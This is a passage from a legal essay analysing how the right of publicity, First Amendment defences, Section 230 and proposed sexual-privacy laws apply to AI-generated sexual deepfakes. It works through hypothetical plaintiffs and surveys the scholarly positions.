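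The third plaintiff is a governor. A cartoonist mocking a tax bill uses an AI tool to draw him as a naked, balloon-shaped figure in bed with a lobbyist. Nobody could mistake the cartoon for a photograph, so it is not a sexual deepfake. Yet the governor can prove the elements of the common-law claim about as easily as the singer can. Everyone recognises him, as Judge Gagliardi recognised Muhammad Ali in a drawing. He did not consent to the cartoon, which brought its author new readers and embarrassed him.

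The governor loses because of the First Amendment. The cartoon distorts him more than the comic book distorted the Winter brothers, and it comments on what he does in office. The law professors Robert Post and Jennifer Rothman note in *The First Amendment and the Right(s) of Publicity* (2020) that the U.S. Supreme Court, in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), protected a parody in which a well-known minister had sex with his mother. A newspaper that printed the cartoon of the governor would have the same defence. If he had sued under section 3344, he would also have to pay the defendant's legal fees.

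The elements of the claim therefore do not distinguish the student's case from the governor's. If a judge reads "advantage" broadly enough to cover the student's claim, the governor's is covered too, and the cartoonist can rely only on the free speech defence. Much of the disagreement about extending the right is over whether that defence is reliable enough.

### The case for a broader right

Tyler von Denlinger, in *Protecting Personal Dignity* (2024), argues for a federal right of publicity against sexual deepfakes. One well-known site received 13,000 such videos in 2022 and drew 16 million views a month. The few state laws that cover these videos generally let a victim sue only the person who made or posted them, who is often anonymous. A federal right would also let victims sue the site, because it would count as federal intellectual property law, which Section 230 does not block even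 in California. The student would then have the same claim as the singer, wherever she lived, and could ask a court to order the site to remove the picture.

To avoid First Amendment challenges, von Denlinger would confine the right to obscene material. This would protect the governor's cartoonist, since obscenity law does not cover work with serious political value. It would also exclude many victims, because sexual material is obscene only if it is patently offensive, and an ordinary nude picture often is not. Obscenity also does not depend on whether the person in the picture consented, and the student's main complaint is the lack of consent.

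In *Dignity and Deepfakes*, Goodyear proposes a way to hold platforms liable without new federal legislation. He argues that deepfakes take away people's control over how they present themselves, damage their reputations and make them ashamed, and that most of this harm comes from circulation. A remedy therefore has to address the injury to dignity and stop the images from spreading. Defamation, false light and intimate-image laws address that injury, but Section 230 blocks such claims against platforms. It doesn't block copyright and trademark claims, but those aren't designed to protect dignity. Goodyear thinks the right of publicity could protect dignity and be enforced against platforms if courts treated it as intellectual property and stopped requiring a commercial use.

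Platforms would then have to remove a deepfake once they knew about it or risk liability. Trademark law already treats online marketplaces roughly this way when they learn of particular counterfeit listings. Goodyear would also have platforms block exact copies of a picture they had already removed. He would let judges consider whether a use was commercial when they weigh free speech, instead of making every plaintiff prove that it was.

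Besides his argument that people choose their victims for some benefit, Goodyear gives three reasons for accepting any advantage, commercial or not. A person loses control of her face whether or not anyone profits. Money alone cannot repair an injury to dignity. And a commercial requirement mostly protects the famous, although students and teachers are victims too. He thinks courts have largely forgotten that the right protects dignity. He searched a case database and found 227 decisions that mentioned the right of publicity near the words "intellectual property", only eleven of which contained the word "dignity".

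Goodyear concedes that his plan depends on contested points of law. It would have little effect in the Ninth Circuit, where many large platforms are based, unless that court abandoned *Perfect 10*. New York's judges cannot drop a requirement that the legislature wrote into section 51. The plan is most realistic where the right rests on common law and no appeals court has yet read Section 230's intellectual property exception narrowly.

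Arnwine (2025) makes a more modest case in *When Deepfakes Make Celebrities a Dime a Dozen*, calling the right of publicity the "best ill-fitting tort available". That is fair for the singer but too generous for the student, who has a poor claim in many states and none in New York.

### Rothman's history and the four interests

Rothman, who wrote the best-known history of the right, also wants courts to take dignity seriously, but she wants a narrower right than the present one. In *The Right of Publicity's Intellectual Property Turn* (2019), she describes the early right of privacy as "the original right of publicity". On her account, people could already bring a claim over the use of their faces before *Haelan*. *From Yale Law School’s Abrams Institute for Freedom of Expression* (2018), a report of one of her lectures, records her view that the right changed when its owner became able to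 transfer it. People had long called it property, but until then it had been personal. Judges then began to treat it as intellectual property and, she argues, gave speech too little protection as a result.

In their joint article, Post and Rothman attribute the confusion in the case law to the use of one tort to protect four different interests. A plaintiff may be defending a performance, the commercial value of her identity, her control over how others use it, or her dignity. They suggest imagining a separate tort for each interest, with its own elements and limits under the First Amendment.

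Post and Rothman classify *Zacchini* as a performance case because the station took a particular act rather than the performer's name or face. Waits sued partly to defend his dignity, since he had refused on principle to do commercials. Post and Rothman group suits over intimate photographs and recordings with dignity claims like his, and the student's claim belongs there too. Justice White's remark about feelings concerned a performance, so it is no obstacle to her claim. An adult performer whose scene someone had altered could bring both a performance claim and a dignity claim.

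Post and Rothman's scheme would give the singer only limited help. It would let celebrities recover for damage to their market value only when the defendant was selling or advertising something that was not itself expressive, such as a portable toilet. They point out that otherwise every bad review of a film star would be unlawful. The singer would therefore need to persuade a court to treat the videos as merchandise rather than expression, or sue for injury to her dignity, as the student would.

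The scheme also limits claims based on dignity. Post and Rothman read the U.S. Supreme Court's decisions as allowing such a claim over public discourse, the speech through which the public forms its opinions, only if the defendant deliberately misled people about the plaintiff's part in the work. They would decide whether a photograph belongs to public discourse by considering how its audience is likely to regard and use it. A judge could reasonably find that a fake picture passed around a group of classmates does not contribute to public discussion. The same finding would be harder to justify for the singer's videos, because the First Amendment protects sexual entertainment for adults.

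Boyd (2022) uses the same four interests to compare American and European approaches to deepfakes. The interests are useful mainly because they require a plaintiff to identify what she has lost. But they are only a guide for judges, and a judge who accepted all of Post and Rothman's reasoning would still have to dismiss the student's claim under section 51.

The law professor Mark Lemley (2019) agrees with Rothman that the right has grown too broad, but he doubts that its history will help narrow it. He points out that the old privacy right was itself a property right, and he finds its history discouraging for people who want strong protection for speech. Post and Rothman's own examples support him. An 1897 bill in New York would have made it a crime to print anybody's portrait in a newspaper or book without written consent, and California passed a similar ban two years later. If a court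 restored the dignity-based right as its supporters imagined it in the 1890s, it would threaten the governor's cartoonist more than the present law does.

### A separate law of sexual privacy

Other scholars would leave the right of publicity to advertising disputes and write separate laws for sexual images. In *Sexual Privacy* (2019), the law professor Danielle Citron argues that people need to manage the boundaries around their bodies and sexuality because these are central to identity. Stall's *From Consent to Control* (2025) reports that Citron thinks existing law is badly suited to digital invasions of this privacy, partly because it developed piecemeal and rests on outdated assumptions. Under this theory, the classmate wronged the student by exposing her sexually to other people. She would not have to show that he gained anything, and Citron has said the law should cover intimate violations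 whether or not they are commercial.

The law professor Mary Anne Franks, in work that Stall summarises, gives four reasons why this kind of abuse is worse online. The attacker can stay anonymous, can reach a huge audience and recruit others from it, and can leave material that is almost impossible to erase. The victim also cannot escape it, because wherever she goes, her colleagues and relatives can find it with a search engine. The right of publicity does not help the student find an anonymous attacker or erase the copies he leaves behind. Citron and Franks have pointed out that most victims of intimate-image abuse cannot afford to sue. A criminal law spares them that cost, though they then depend on a prosecutor to pursue the case.

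Stall agrees that sexual deepfakes need their own law but criticises the laws written so far for depending on consent. Such rules assume that someone had a chance to say yes or no, but the person in a deepfake usually learns of it after other people have seen it, and may have had no contact with its maker. Stall proposes a "post-consent" framework, which would protect people's continuing control over their digital identities instead of looking for a single act of permission.

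Her criticism is only partly convincing. A law against sharing a sexual deepfake without consent already easily covers a woman who was never asked, because the defendant can't point to any permission. Stall's idea is more useful when the person once gave some form of consent. An actor might approve one digitally altered nude scene and later find that the studio had used the same scan of her body in another film. A law based on continuing control would let her object to the second film even if she had signed a broad consent form for the first.

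Stall also treats sexual deepfakes as a form of discrimination, because nearly all of them depict women. A separate law has a clear advantage here, because a publicity suit treats each picture as a private dispute over one person's identity. The court has no reason to consider whether the defendant's conduct is part of a pattern that drives women off the internet.

The separate approach also has drawbacks. Its definitions of sexual material can leave out pictures like Grok's bikini images, and state laws of this kind cannot overcome Section 230, so a victim could reasonably want both kinds of claim.

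### The free speech objection

Critics of the right of publicity worry most about its effect on people like the cartoonist. Post and Rothman point out that the *Restatement*'s rule against using a name or likeness for one's own "use or benefit" would cover biographers, historians and newspapers if read literally. Many states added a commercial requirement to prevent this, and courts could not easily drop it only in cases like the student's.

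Supporters of extension reply that the First Amendment would still protect the biographer. Goodyear compares the tests courts use in publicity cases to fair use, which the U.S. Supreme Court has treated as a safeguard for speech within copyright law. He adds that a general rule about identity is more likely to survive constitutional review because it does not single out sexual or political speech. In his view, a journalist can usually report on a deepfake in words without showing it.

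The courts' record in applying those tests supports the critics. Post and Rothman list pairs of cases in which courts reached opposite results on posters, comic books, video games and films about real people. They also count roughly 18 published publicity decisions in the 1970s and 112 in the 2010s. A cartoonist who cannot predict how a court would rule may drop a drawing, even if she would have won after three years in court.

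In *A Mask That Eats into the Face*, Tushnet (2015) finds that courts are more likely to rule against a defendant who used a picture alone than one who surrounded it with words. She argues that celebrities should not have general control over information about themselves. Goodyear acknowledges that a notice system would also put genuine videos at risk. A governor filmed taking a bribe could report the video as a deepfake, and a cautious platform might remove it.

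These objections are strong against a broad right over every use of a face, but much weaker against a rule limited to realistic sexual pictures. Thomas Kadri wants courts to give expression more protection in publicity cases, but he accepts that everyone has a narrow interest in preventing certain uses of their image. A legislature can define that interest in advance, as New York and California have done, so that a cartoonist knows she is safe before she draws. She would not have the same assurance if a judge stretched the word "advantage" to help one sympathetic plaintiff.

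### Whether someone else could license the image

A woman who has sold her publicity rights may have to rely on the buyer to sue over a deepfake. Worse, the buyer might license one. Suppose the singer, at nineteen, signed a contract giving her record company all rights in her likeness. Years later, the company licenses her face to a maker of sexual videos. She objects, and the video maker answers that the owner of the right has consented.

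In reply, she could ask a court to read the contract narrowly, following the rule in *Pavesich* that consent to one use is not consent to every use. She could also argue that the company bought only her commercial right and that she kept her privacy claims, since Judge Frank described the right of publicity as separate from privacy. But she would be arguing over the wording of a contract to keep control of how her own body is depicted.

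Goodyear notes that critics object to the intellectual property label because it allows publicity rights to be transferred against a person's will as well as sold. A creditor, for example, might try to seize a bankrupt actress's publicity rights. In *The Inalienable Right of Publicity* (2012), Rothman concluded that the law should forbid or severely limit transfers during a person's life because an identity, unlike a finished book, can't be separated from its owner.

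A legislature could adopt that limit and still let people license particular uses. The remaining difficulty is Section 230, because Judge Laplante's reasoning in *Friendfinder* depended partly on the right being transferable. If courts made the right of publicity purely personal, a platform could argue that it was no longer intellectual property, and the student would lose the main advantage of Goodyear's plan.

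Goodyear needs courts to accept both descriptions of the right at once. This is possible, since copyright law also protects some personal interests of artists, but a court that dislikes the result could easily refuse. Congress could remove the problem by declaring a right to be intellectual property while restricting its sale, as the NO FAKES bill would. The objection is therefore a good reason to prefer legislation to extension by the courts, but a weaker reason to oppose extension altogether.

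### What a market measure misses

A court that measures harm by market value can give the singer a large award and the student almost nothing. Economic theories of the right do offer ordinary people some protection. In *Fraley v. Facebook* (2011), which Post and Rothman discuss, users objected that the company had turned their names and pictures into advertisements aimed at their friends. The court let the suit proceed because such endorsements were worth measurable money to Facebook. But this reasoning depends on an advertiser, so it does not extend to the student, whose classmate was not selling anything.

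Market value is an odd measure of damages even for the singer. Her lawyer could ask what she would have charged to appear in a sexual video, but she would have refused at any price. If the court used her usual advertising fee, it would compensate her for a job she might have accepted, but her complaint is that nobody should have been able to put her in the video at all.

Goodyear reports that in a study by the law professor Matthew Kugler and Carly Pace, people thought deepfakes of friends and other private individuals were worse than deepfakes of celebrities, which is the reverse of how a scale based on market value would rank them.

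Courts do not have to use such a scale, as the award to Waits for his hurt feelings shows. Post and Rothman note that California's legislature created section 3344 partly to give fixed damages to ordinary citizens whose identities had no commercial value. The amount is now too small to serve that purpose, but California's deepfake statute takes the same approach with larger sums.

### Whether a label cures the harm

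Kugler and Pace (2021), in *Deepfake Privacy*, found that labeling sexual deepfakes as fictional did not make people consider them less wrong. If the wrong were deception, a clear label should have mostly removed it. They tested this in three survey studies. In the main one, they asked a representative sample of American adults to judge different deepfake videos, some sexual and some not, and varied whether a label identified the video as fictional. People considered the sexual videos extremely harmful, and an overwhelming majority wanted criminal penalties for making them without consent.

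Labeling made a substantial difference to how people judged the non-sexual deepfakes, which suggests that participants had noticed and understood the labels. People also judged these videos less harshly when they did not show damaging conduct such as illegal drug use. Participants treated most deepfakes, but not sexual ones, as a kind of lie.

The two follow-up studies fit this reading. In one, participants wanted the makers of deepfakes to face civil as well as criminal liability. In the other, participants thought that making and sharing a sexual deepfake was as harmful as sharing a real intimate picture without consent, and slightly more blameworthy.

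These studies measured the opinions of onlookers rather than the suffering of victims, but victims' own accounts suggest the same conclusion. Stall quotes Breeze Liu, who learned from a friend that someone had put her face on pornographic images. Liu described counting the views and thinking of each viewer as someone who had violated her, without mentioning whether they believed the pictures were real.

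A later Ipsos survey asked a broader question. Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds* (2025) reports that 84 percent of respondents wanted protection against unauthorised use of a person's voice or likeness. This shows wide support for some kind of law, but it cannot show how much a label on a sexual picture would matter to people.

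The findings pose a problem for Post and Rothman's scheme. If a sexual deepfake counts as public discourse, they would require proof that its maker deliberately misled people. Labeling the deepfake as fake could therefore defeat the singer's claim, even though most people would think she was wronged just as badly. Post and Rothman could answer that a survey showing public disapproval is not enough to justify liability, because the U.S. Supreme Court has repeatedly held that the government may not ban an idea merely because society finds it offensive.

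Kugler and Pace therefore rest their constitutional argument on privacy. They argue that because people see the same kind of harm in fabricated and real sexual pictures, courts should judge both under the rules for intimate-image laws, not the stricter rules for defamation. The surveys support the claim about harm, but the objection remains that courts in cases like *Casillas* were protecting real, private pictures.

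Even if labels do not matter, it helps the cartoonist that nobody could believe her drawing, because viewers see nothing in it that looks like the governor's naked body. Viewers of a labelled deepfake know that the student never posed, but they still see what looks like her naked body. If labels are no defence, the law therefore needs a separate requirement that the picture look real. New York and California's deepfake laws and the DEFIANCE bill were written for realistic pictures, but the common-law right of publicity has no such requirement, as Ali's success over a drawing shows.
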